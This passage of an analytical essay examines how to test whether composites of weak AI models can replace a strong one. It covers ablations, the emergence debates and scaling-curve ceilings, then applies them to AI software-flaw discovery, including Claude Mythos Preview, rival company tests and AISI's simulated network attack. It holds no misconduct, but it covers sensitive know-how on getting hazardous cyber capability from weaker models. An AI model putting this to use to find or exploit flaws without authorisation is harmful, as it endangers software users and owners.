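A composite's score is of little use without the score of one component working alone, with the same tools and the same freedom to clear its context. *Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) tested open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as plain models, as single agents with tools, and as teams. The single agents offered the best balance of performance and cost, while the teams added overhead for little gain.

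The comparison should also include a single component with voting, given the same budget as the composite, because a simple vote beat most of the automated frameworks in the audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues. If the composite can retry until a verifier accepts its answer, the single component should be allowed to do so too.

The strong model needs a good scaffold of its own. *AOrchestra* (2026) gives results for several models both in ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and in a scaffold whose main agent creates helpers as needed.

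| Model | ReAct: accuracy / cost per task | AOrchestra: accuracy / cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47% / $0.03 | 68% / $0.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54% / $0.19 | 72% / $0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49% / $0.07 | 80% / $0.79 |

The DeepSeek composite scored 14 points higher than Claude running in the simple loop, and it cost less. When both used the better scaffold, Claude scored four points higher but cost more than six times as much. Someone with 14 cents to spend per task would still choose DeepSeek, but the first comparison greatly exaggerates how well it replaces Claude.

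### Strength from outside the weak components

A composite can beat all three baselines for reasons other than the ability of its weak models. People supplied the whole strategy in the million-step puzzle and designed the split by hand in the share-trading experiment. In many coding tests, the benchmark's own tests serve as a nearly perfect verifier. In some security tests in 2026, the small models received the relevant code already isolated.

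Whether such help should count depends on who could get it. Anyone can use a calculator or a search engine, so a composite may use them too. If the composite's planner is the restricted model, the composite isn't evidence that people can do without that model. Human help falls in between, because anyone can reuse a good published way of splitting up the task, but guidance during a run requires an expert every time.

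Much of a composite's strength often comes from its planner. When Qwen3-8B replaced Gemini 3 Flash as AOrchestra's main agent, with Gemini still doing the subtasks, accuracy fell from 80% to 57%. Fine-tuning Qwen for the role raised accuracy to 68%. If a strong model wrote the training examples, some of the composite's strength also comes from outside it.

*PEAR* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Performance was around 50% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash carrying out the steps. It was only about 30% with 2.0 Flash as planner, even when a newer Flash model carried out the steps. The mixed teams of Kim and colleagues showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction, so each system is worth testing separately.

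A weak planner may fail simply because it doesn't send results to the agents that need them. In simulations for *OrchBench* (2026), the weaker of two planners lost much of its score this way. Without the penalties for missing transfers and for compressing text, the two planners scored almost the same. Ordinary code that forwards the right results might therefore replace part of what a strong planner contributes.

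Counting weak components can also mislead, because a composite made mostly of weak models may still depend on a strong one. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) tested a group of agents that operate phones, using an 8-billion-parameter model for every agent except one, called the Cortex. Success hardly changed, but the cost per task fell only from $1.26 to $1.12, which suggests that the strong model in the Cortex accounted for most of the computation. *AgentCollab* (2026) describes a small model that hands over to a large one when it gets stuck. This raised one small model's score on hard mathematics problems from 8% to 21%, but the gain came from the large model.

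A composite's score can also come mostly from its tools. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests every combination of five scaffold parts with an 8-billion-parameter model. On school mathematics problems, all five parts together scored 24% and tools alone scored 22%, while the best combination of three parts scored 43%.

### Replacing one part at a time

A researcher can find out where the composite's strength comes from by listing everything in it that isn't a weak component and choosing a weak replacement for each.

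| Outside part | Weak replacement |
|---|---|
| Strong planner | A component with the same instructions |
| Split designed by a person | A split that a component writes, or equal batches |
| Perfect verifier | A component's own judgement, or tests it writes |
| Tool that does the hard part | The component's unaided work |
| Person who picks the best run | A random pick |

The researcher then freezes the design and runs the full composite on new tasks. They then replace one part, rerun the same tasks, and restore that part before replacing another. The final version replaces all the parts at once.

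This last version matters because outside parts can compensate for each other. Suppose a composite succeeds 60% of the time with a strong planner and a strong verifier, 55% when either one is replaced with a weak model, and 20% when both are. Replacing one part lowers the success rate by only 5 points, because the strong planner avoids most of the errors that the strong verifier would catch. Replacing both lowers it by 40. The *Shapley value* divides that loss between the parts by averaging each part's effect over every order of replacement. Replacing the planner lowers the success rate by 5 points if the verifier is still strong and by 35 if it is already weak, so the planner's share is 20 points, and so is the verifier's. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies this method to the planning, reasoning and action parts of agents. With five parts, the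 method requires testing 32 versions of the composite, so a researcher who can't test them all should at least test the one with every part replaced.

When one model is swapped for another, nothing else should change. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) reports an experiment on turning spoken-style requests into robot plans. The score rose by 0.157 when Gemini 2.5 Pro became the planner, but the helper models changed at the same time. Based on a control run, 0.117 of the gain was attributable to a newer generation of open-weight model and only 0.039 to Gemini.

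Detecting a small drop also takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 47% to 37%, a researcher needs about 380 ledgers for each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same ledgers. The phone study's interval ran from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 7, so replacing the other agents may have done some harm that the study could not detect.

Human help is harder to replace, so the researcher should log it from the start. The log should include the hours spent on the design, any abandoned versions, and whether the designer had seen the test tasks or their answers. It should also include every intervention during the runs and what the person intervening knew at the time. The researcher could then report a result as "47% correct, after six hours of design by an accountant who had not seen the test ledgers, with no help during the runs".

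## Telling a smooth rise, a plateau and a collapse apart

Two people can see different patterns in the same grid of scores. A researcher can avoid much of this disagreement by deciding before the runs which results would count against each pattern.

### Three claims that data could refute

A *smooth rise* means that, at a given task length, success keeps increasing as the component models get stronger, and the fitted curve has no ceiling below the strong reference's score. The claim of a smooth rise is wrong if the whole 95% interval for the ceiling lies below that score.

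A *plateau* means that the fitted ceiling is below the reference and that more copies or attempts do not raise it. A clear gain would rule out a plateau, but failing to find a gain doesn't establish one, because a small test can easily miss a gain of 20 points. If a composite scores about 68%, measuring the effect of extra copies to within five points either way takes about 670 ledgers for each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same ledgers.

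A *collapse* means that the natural logarithm of the composite's success rate falls faster per added step than the reference's, by more than a factor the researcher chooses in advance. In the bottom row of the first invented grid, the composite's success rate fell from 86% to 47% between 50 and 250 entries. Its logarithm fell by 0.0030 per entry, compared with 0.0019 for the reference. That is about one and a half times as fast, which is a modest disadvantage, so the limit should be higher. With a limit of four, a collapsed composite would have less than a quarter of the reference's horizon if error rates are constant.

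These claims can overlap, and all three can be false. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined how single models' scores on 46 tasks changed as the models grew. Only 18 tasks improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. Composites built from such models could follow any of these patterns, so the test must allow "none of the three" as a verdict.

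### How marking turns steady gains into a jump

Suppose each new component makes half as many errors as the one before. The table applies the p^L formula to a ledger of 250 entries.

| Error rate per entry | Average number of wrong entries | Ledgers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 20 | 0% |
| 4% | 10 | 0% |
| 2% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 1.25 | 29% |
| 0.25% | 0.6 | 53% |

The middle column improves by the same factor from each row to the next. The last column seems not to change for three rows, and then the ability appears.

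Researchers have argued about such jumps in single models since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. The paper concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a dangerous ability could also appear without warning.

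"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" itself raises the possibility that requiring an exact match might disguise gradual gains as a sudden one. On six tasks, small models were assigning more probability to the right answers even though their ordinary scores had not moved. But the paper describes this explanation as incomplete, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to pick a category, and because exact-match scoring does not explain why the quality of intermediate steps suddenly rose above chance.

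In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the objection into a general explanation. If the error rate per token falls smoothly as models grow, a score that requires every token to be right will seem to jump. They tested this on four GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would need correcting, the jumps became smooth curves. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models performed above chance under the original scoring.

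Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had reported many sudden jumps in performance. Over 92% of the reported jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or a multiple-choice grade. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which gives credit for a probability that is nearly right. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

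### The jumps that remained

Changing the score did not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions during training, measuring accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after the model's error in predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level.

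Other critics questioned how Schaeffer and colleagues had identified jumps in BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues used a measure that divides the overall gain by a typical difference between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would see a jump in these scores, but the measure comes to 8.5, which is below the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used.

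*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a third explanation, that jumps can come from random variation between training runs. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random seed at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the chance of landing in the successful group rose gradually. Someone who trains only one model at each size will see a jump when a model happens to land in the successful group after a smaller one did not. The two groups still appeared when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score.

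They found something similar in larger models. They reset the top layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways and retrained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions learned to answer in the right format and others almost never did. Every version of a model three times the size learned to do so.

Each released model comes from one training history, which a researcher building a composite can't repeat. If a composite suddenly improves when a new component replaces an old one, the cause may be one lucky training run. Using two or three models at each level of strength, preferably from different developers, would help show whether other models of the same strength produce the same jump.

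The argument has narrowed since 2023. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that how answers are marked explains only some of the reported jumps, and that nobody yet knows which jumps reflect a change inside the model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test that suits the ledger task well. The researcher gives each system a continuous score and an all-or-nothing score, then fits a curve to the continuous scores below the jump to predict where the all-or-nothing score should rise. For composites, the researcher would measure the error rate per entry in the weaker ones, extrapolate it to the stronger ones, and predict how many whole ledgers those will get right. If the all-or-nothing score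 jumps well before the predicted point, or the error rate itself jumps, the result needs another explanation. Perhaps the components have become good enough to detect their own mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also checking whether a jump persists across different prompts and appears in separate subsets of the test.

A jump in scores can matter even if it comes from how the task is marked. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is partly about what a score means for mastery of the task. The charity can't file a reconciliation with five wrong entries, so for its purposes the ability does appear late. Whole-ledger success is the right measure of whether a composite can do the job, but errors per entry are more useful for predicting when it will be able to.

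*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes testing whether a composite's components together carry information about the outcome that no component carries alone. For example, if one component has the total deposits and another has the total withdrawals, working out the balance takes both. This test avoids the choice of score. In one experiment the paper describes, groups of ten agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The groups carried such joint information, but it did not predict success by itself, and the agents also had to be aligned on the goal. A composite can therefore pass this test and still fall well short of a strong model.

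### A formula that cannot show a plateau

The choice of curve can also decide the verdict. AIRA2, a system from Meta, enters machine-learning competitions using several copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each copy writes and tests a solution, and an evolutionary search passes the better solutions to other copies to modify or combine. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, scored it on 30 past competitions by percentile rank, which is 100 for first place and 0 for last. With N copies working for t hours, they found that the average rank closely followed

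P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α log(γt + 1) log(βN + 1).

The fitted values are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854, with logarithms to base 10. The formula accounts for 98% of the variation in the results.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues required their formula, before fitting it, to have P approach 100 as the number of copies or hours grows. They state this openly, and it does little harm to their main purpose, which is to divide a computing budget between copies and hours. But the formula could not have levelled off at 80 or 90 whatever the data, so its good fit is not evidence that enough copies would bring P to 100.

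A lower ceiling fits the published results just as well. With 90 in place of 100 in the formula, and α, γ and β set to 2.2, 1.3 and 2.5, the typical error on the nine published averages for one, four and eight copies is 1.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the original formula. Testing many more copies would hardly help distinguish the two versions. For a thousand copies working for 72 hours, one predicts a rank of 89 and the other 84. Under the original formula, reaching a rank of 95 would take about 76 million copies.

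Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept β unchanged, adjusted α and γ using runs with one and two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then used the formula to predict the results for eight copies, with a typical error of 3.6 points. This is good evidence for the formula within the range they tested, but the height of the ceiling makes little difference there.

Estimating the ceiling instead of fixing it helps only if the data are sufficient to determine it. A reader commenting on *How to game the METR plot* fitted METR's results with an S-shaped curve whose top and bottom could vary. The estimated top was about 70% success when the very short tasks were excluded and slightly above 100%, which is impossible, when they were included. The reader had language models do the fitting and checked it only lightly. Extra free parameters can also make predictions worse. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions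 on time horizon results* (2026), the curve that best predicted held-out tasks used the same slope for every model.

### An ensemble law that estimates a limit

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, did let the data set the limit. They measured how well 71 open-weight models, alone and in groups, predicted a fixed collection of texts. Their formula is

L = A × P^(−α) + L∞,

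where L is the prediction error, or loss, and P is the total number of parameters in the group. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large P became. They estimated it at 2.21 for single models and 1.25 for groups.

Unlike AIRA2's formula, this one allows for the possibility that combining models gives no better a limit than using one model. That was the result for pairs from the same family, which had a limit of 2.23. Pairs from different families had a limit of 2.04. This agrees with the evidence from voting that copies of one model share too many errors.

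But the limit of 1.25 describes an ideal group that no one could build. For each text, Lu and colleagues gave the group the loss of whichever member did best, which they could know only afterwards. A real group would have to pick that member without seeing the answer. Under their rule, adding a model can never increase the loss, so the law could not have shown a group getting worse as it grew.

The estimate for single models also rests on only 12 points, and the groups could include strong models as well as weak ones. Predicting text doesn't involve handoffs or a task length, either. The law supports the idea that varied models have complementary strengths, but it provides almost no evidence about whether weak models can finish a long ledger.

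### What zero successes can show

No formula can make up for too few runs. If a composite's true success rate is r, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest plausible rate, r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Zero successes in 20 runs is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%, which falls to about 3% if there are still no successes after 100 runs.

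The difference between a low success rate and zero matters if someone can retry until a check passes. A composite with a 14% success rate would need about seven attempts on average, which may be practical, so reporting its 20 failures as a collapse to zero would be a serious mistake.

Schaeffer and colleagues gave small test sets as a second reason for apparent jumps, because a weak model that rarely succeeds can look completely unable to do the task. A composite that succeeds 2% of the time has a two-in-three chance of scoring zero in 20 runs. Likewise, 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of 86%, so they don't show that a composite has matched a reference that succeeds 98% of the time.

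### From a table to a verdict

Suppose a researcher tests four components in the same scaffold. Five copies of the component vote on every entry, and one of them writes a short handoff note after every five entries. Each score comes from 400 new ledgers, and the researcher has set the threshold for a collapse at four times the reference's loss.

| Component's error rate per entry | 10 entries | 50 entries | 250 entries |
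|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 87% | 45% | 2% |
| 2% | 93% | 62% | 8% |
| 1% | 95% | 73% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 77% | 26% |
| *Strong reference* | 98% | 90% | 61% |

The last column looks like a smooth rise. Each halving of the error rate adds six to ten points. If that continued, the composite would catch up with the reference after four or five more halvings. An S-shaped curve with its top fixed at 100% fits all four scores to within three points and predicts a match even sooner, at an error rate of about 0.15%.

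The researcher then fits a curve that allows a ceiling. If the scaffold removes a fixed share of the components' errors and adds some of its own, the log-loss (minus the natural logarithm of the success rate) should be a straight line against the component's error rate. The four log-losses are 3.91, 2.53, 1.71 and 1.35, and they lie almost exactly on the line

log-loss = 0.97 + 0.75 × (error rate in per cent).

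The 0.97 would remain even if the components made no mistakes on any entry. It corresponds to a ceiling of 38% (95% interval 31% to 46%), well below the reference's 61%.

The same four scores thus support very different forecasts. For a component that errs on 0.125% of entries, the S-shaped curve predicts about 66% success and the straight line about 35%. Testing such a component, if one existed, would show which curve forecasts better.

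The researcher doesn't have one, so they use fifteen copies per vote instead of five. The strongest composite's score rises from 26% to 29%, and the top of its interval is only 33%. They also have a script supply the correct answer to every entry, so the components write only the handoff notes. The composite now scores 37%, close to the predicted ceiling. Neither change brings the composite near the reference, so this scaffold has a plateau at 250 entries.

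To check for a collapse, the researcher compares how much log success the composite and the reference lose per entry between 50 and 250 entries. The composite loses 8.0, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.8 times as much as the reference, in order from the weakest component to the strongest. The interval for the strongest component is 2.1 to 3.7, which is below the limit of four. The collapse is therefore local, because it occurs with the weakest components and fades as they improve.

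The most obvious possible cause is errors in the handoff notes. By the p^L formula, one copy of the strongest component working alone would score about 29%, so the handoffs lower the composite's score by at least as much as voting raises it. The researcher lets the components write longer notes, and the composite's score rises to 54%, above the whole interval for the old ceiling. The original scaffold had plateaued, but that conclusion did not hold for the same components with better notes.

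### Why a failure proves less than a success

A composite that works shows that its task can be split among those components, but a failure doesn't rule this out, because another way of splitting the task might work.

In a real example, AIRA2 compared eight copies that could build on one another's solutions with eight that worked separately, with only the best solution submitted. Without sharing, the average rank was 64.0 after 24 hours and 65.2 after 72, which looks like a plateau. With sharing, it was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Someone who had tested only the copies that worked separately might have attributed the limit to the model, when it came from the lack of sharing.

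Failed attempts are still some evidence that no workable split exists. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists, and that if it does, a competent attempt would find it 30% of the time. One failed attempt lowers the chance that it exists to 41%, and five independent failures lower it to 14%. A single genuine success would raise it to 100%. In practice, the chance should fall more slowly if the attempts are minor variations on one scaffold, because their failures are not independent.

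Explanations of failure can also be wrong. GPT-3, given one example, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general kind of architecture, simply by being much larger.

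A failure is more informative when the researcher can trace it to a particular step. If a component gets the currency conversion wrong in all of a thousand attempts, even with a clear instruction and all the relevant data, any split that gives it that step will almost certainly fail. A different split might avoid the step.

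## Applying the test to a hazardous capability: finding software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access so that they could repair important software first. Within ten days, three security companies had published tests of whether publicly available models would find the same flaws as Mythos Preview. The tests covered only flaws that maintainers had already repaired. Their results differed, largely because the companies gave the models different amounts of help.

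### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outsiders could check only a small part of this, because over 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed and Anthropic withheld the details. Professional contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

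The claim covers both *discovery*, which means finding a flaw, and *exploitation*, which means turning it into a working attack. The gap between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that anyone could use, was wider in exploitation. In an exploitation test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the test.

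Mythos Preview also worked as part of a composite. Anthropic's scaffold first had the model rate how likely each file was to contain a flaw. Separate copies then worked on separate files, and a final copy reviewed their reports. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A fair test must therefore also give the weaker models many attempts and a comparable way of choosing files.

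Anthropic benefits commercially from a reputation for powerful models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If the report is right, the restriction is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, but this doesn't affect whether the test results are correct.

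### Small models and code isolated by hand

The first challenge came from AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, extracted the relevant code for two of the showcased flaws by hand and gave it to eight smaller or cheaper models, along with some background on what the code did.

All eight models recognised the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest was gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120B explained it fully, and one other model, Kimi K2, came close. Qwen3 32B correctly called the FreeBSD flaw critical but declared the OpenBSD code robust.

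A model that called all code flawed would also have scored eight out of eight on FreeBSD. After publication, a reader found that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired version. Fort then ran six of the models three times on each version. They caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that was right every time. Most of the models had described the original flaw accurately, so they weren't just guessing, but they couldn't reliably tell when it had been fixed.

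Fort describes these as narrow probes, not tests of finding flaws in a whole codebase. He divides security work into searching a codebase for suspicious functions, detecting flaws in them, checking the findings, writing repairs and sometimes building exploits. His test mainly covers detection. He argues that a good scaffold would do the searching, but this first test gave no evidence that one could.

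It did show that model size is a poor measure of component strength for this work. In a separate test, Fort gave more than 25 models a short piece of code that looks flawed but isn't. Several small models got it right, while most of the larger ones from OpenAI and Anthropic got it wrong. This was a single example, but Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* also found an odd ranking, with Mythos 15th of 17 configurations on the share of known flaws of one kind that it found. The comparison was uneven, because a language model judged Mythos's answers while fixed rules judged the others', and Mythos was set up to look for many kinds of flaw at once.

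### The same flaws with less help

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, objected that Fort had pulled "the needle out of the haystack". Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on the same two flaws, with eight runs each. The models received the whole file in one condition and only the flawed function in the other. The table shows the number of runs in which the model reported the function containing the FreeBSD flaw as its main finding.

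| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, did poorly in both conditions. On OpenBSD, it gave the right function as its main finding in only one of 40 whole-file runs. When given only the function, it described all three parts of the flaw in four of 40 runs, and in one of those four it still concluded that the code was safe.

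Much of the models' success therefore came from isolating the code. Semgrep goes further in its headline, claiming that none of the models finds the two flaws "without extremely revealing hints". Whether that is true depends partly on how the answers are marked. Given the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of its eight runs, but only after a wrong first finding. Someone using those answers would have found the flaw only by reading past the main finding.

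Eight runs are also very few compared with Anthropic's thousand. A model that finds a flaw in 2% of runs would usually miss it in all eight, but would have an 87% chance of finding it at least once in a hundred runs.

Vidoc Security, which also sells flaw-finding software, used a procedure closer to Anthropic's. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested two models on flaws in five projects, using an open-source coding agent. The model under test first divided a file into pieces. Separate copies of the model then examined the pieces and could also look at other files in the project.

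| Flaw in | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Botan (cryptography) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| wolfSSL (cryptography) | partly | partly |
| FFmpeg (video) | partly | partly |

On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of Semgrep's eight runs, where one copy read the whole file, and in all three of Vidoc's, where copies worked on small pieces that no person had to choose. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Splitting the file is the obvious explanation, but the companies also used different prompts and marked the results differently, so we can't be sure how much of the improvement came from splitting.

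A person still chose the file, which saves a lot of money. Vidoc spent less than $30 per file, and FreeBSD's core has about 35,000 files, so scanning them all at that price would cost up to about $1 million. The model also divided the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces, only one of which contained the flaw. Vidoc doesn't report how many false alarms the other 41 produced, although it says checking the output is the main difficulty.

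All three companies reached conclusions that suit their products. AISLE argues that the system around the model matters more than the model, and it sells such a system. Vidoc ends with a pitch for its own software. Semgrep found that choosing suspicious code with fixed rules beats showing a model the whole file, and it calls this result "not unwelcome to Semgrep". This doesn't make the results wrong, and AISLE and Semgrep published theirs in detail. The companies disagree about how much help it is fair to give a model, and readers can judge that from the set-ups.

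### Searching without being told where to look

Fort then ran a test without hand-isolated code. *System Over Model* describes a scanner that examined the roughly 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core one at a time. GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model in that series, wrote a briefing on each file, looked for flaws and then reviewed its own findings in several rounds. The model could search the codebase for text but could not run code. Ordinary software decided which file came next.

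Before the full scan, Fort tested six models in this scaffold on the file with the showcased FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm about it in one of 18 runs on the repaired version. Three of these models had raised four false alarms in nine runs in the earlier test on repaired code, but raised only one with the scaffold. The repeated reviews may have helped, but there were few runs, and the prompts and the amount of code also changed.

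After the model's own review, the full scan left hundreds of findings, more than anyone would want to check, even though 350 would be only one for every hundred files. Fort ranked them by confidence, and people checked the top 30 to 40 using coding assistants. Several were real, previously unknown flaws. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old.

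Fort's scans and tests cost under $100 in total model charges, excluding the reviewers' time. This is good evidence that a cheap composite can find some real flaws in a large codebase, but not that it can find most of the flaws Mythos Preview would. Fort expects the scanner to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, and he doesn't report that the scanner found the showcased OpenBSD flaw.

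Later in 2026, a larger study used an even smaller model. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) searched more than 4,000 software projects and confirmed 187 flaws, 160 of them high or critical in severity. Fixed programs picked out suspicious functions, and a model with 4 billion parameters scored each one to set the order of review. People and stronger coding agents then checked the candidates.

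The small model contributed fairly little. It would score a flawed function above a sound one 73% of the time, but above the repaired version of the same function only 56% of the time, slightly better than chance. De Wachter and colleagues also compared its ordering with a random one, a control that few such studies include. For 75 known flaws, the model's ordering put the flawed function among a software project's first 25 candidates 21% of the time, compared with about 15% expected from a random ordering. Most of the project's success therefore came from the programs that found candidates and the agents and people who checked them.

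*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a smaller scale, using a test program with nine planted flaws. A pipeline that combined a 1.2-billion-parameter model with handmade parts found all nine. Without those parts, the same model found none that a crash could confirm, though it cited the right line for two.

Strong models can also supply the plan. SRLabs, a security consultancy, had Claude design a code review from the list of files and other descriptions of the project. A small Qwen model, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token, then read the code on a laptop. According to Nohl's *Beyond Fable*, the Qwen model reported 49 problems in a financial application, while Claude Opus 4.6 reported 43 with a similar plan and 22 with a single prompt. The reported problems weren't confirmed, so the extra findings may include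 many false alarms. The result is about as strong as the earlier ones in which another model did the planning, and it doesn't show that the small model could have designed the review.

A small model may soon be able to choose the files itself. *Antares* (2026), from Cisco, describes a 3-billion-parameter model that came close to GPT-5.5 at locating flawed files in 500 tasks across 290 real codebases, given only the general category of flaw. It was trained specifically for this work, so it is a much stronger component here than a typical model of its size.

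Combining models to find more flaws also tends to produce more false alarms. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) had four agents review the same code and reported a flaw if any of them did. This raised the share of flaws found by 17 percentage points over a single agent, but over half of the alarms were false. The problem gets much worse in ordinary code, where flaws are rare. If one function in a thousand is flawed, and a composite catches 80% of flaws but also flags 5% of sound functions, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

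### The cells that remain empty

| Test | Models | Code searched | How it was divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, first test | Eight smaller models | One function | By hand |
| Semgrep | Five, including three leading ones | One file or one function | Not at all, or by hand |
| Vidoc | Two leading public models | One file | By the tested model |
| AISLE, scanner | Mostly GPT-5.4 nano | About 35,000 files | By fixed software |
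| De Wachter and colleagues | One 4-billion-parameter model | Over 4,000 projects | By fixed software |

None of these tests ran Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so they all lack a proper strong reference. The first three also used flaws that Mythos Preview was already known to have found, which guarantees the reference a perfect score. A fairer comparison would use repaired flaws found by various people and tools, and would report each system's false alarms at the same cost.

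The amount of code is also a misleading measure of task length. Scanning 35,000 files consists of 35,000 short tasks, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. A component that spots a flaw two times in three will find it 89% of the time if it gets two independent looks. If it had to complete 32 dependent steps with the same accuracy at each step, it would succeed about twice in a million attempts. The scanner therefore fills a cell for short tasks repeated many times, and gives almost no information about long ones.

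Fort and Vidoc also did not test whether their systems could produce a complete working attack, though Fort asked some models to discuss exploitation. Mythos Preview stood out most in its ability to produce such attacks. Epoch AI's independent review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

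Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery. In April and May, serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to well over twice their 2025 level, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The challenges to Anthropic therefore mostly tested discovery, where weaker models were already close, and they don't show that a composite could replace Mythos Preview for exploitation.

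### A simulated network with 32 steps

The best evidence on long hazardous tasks comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. It built a simulated company network in which an AI agent has to complete 32 connected steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

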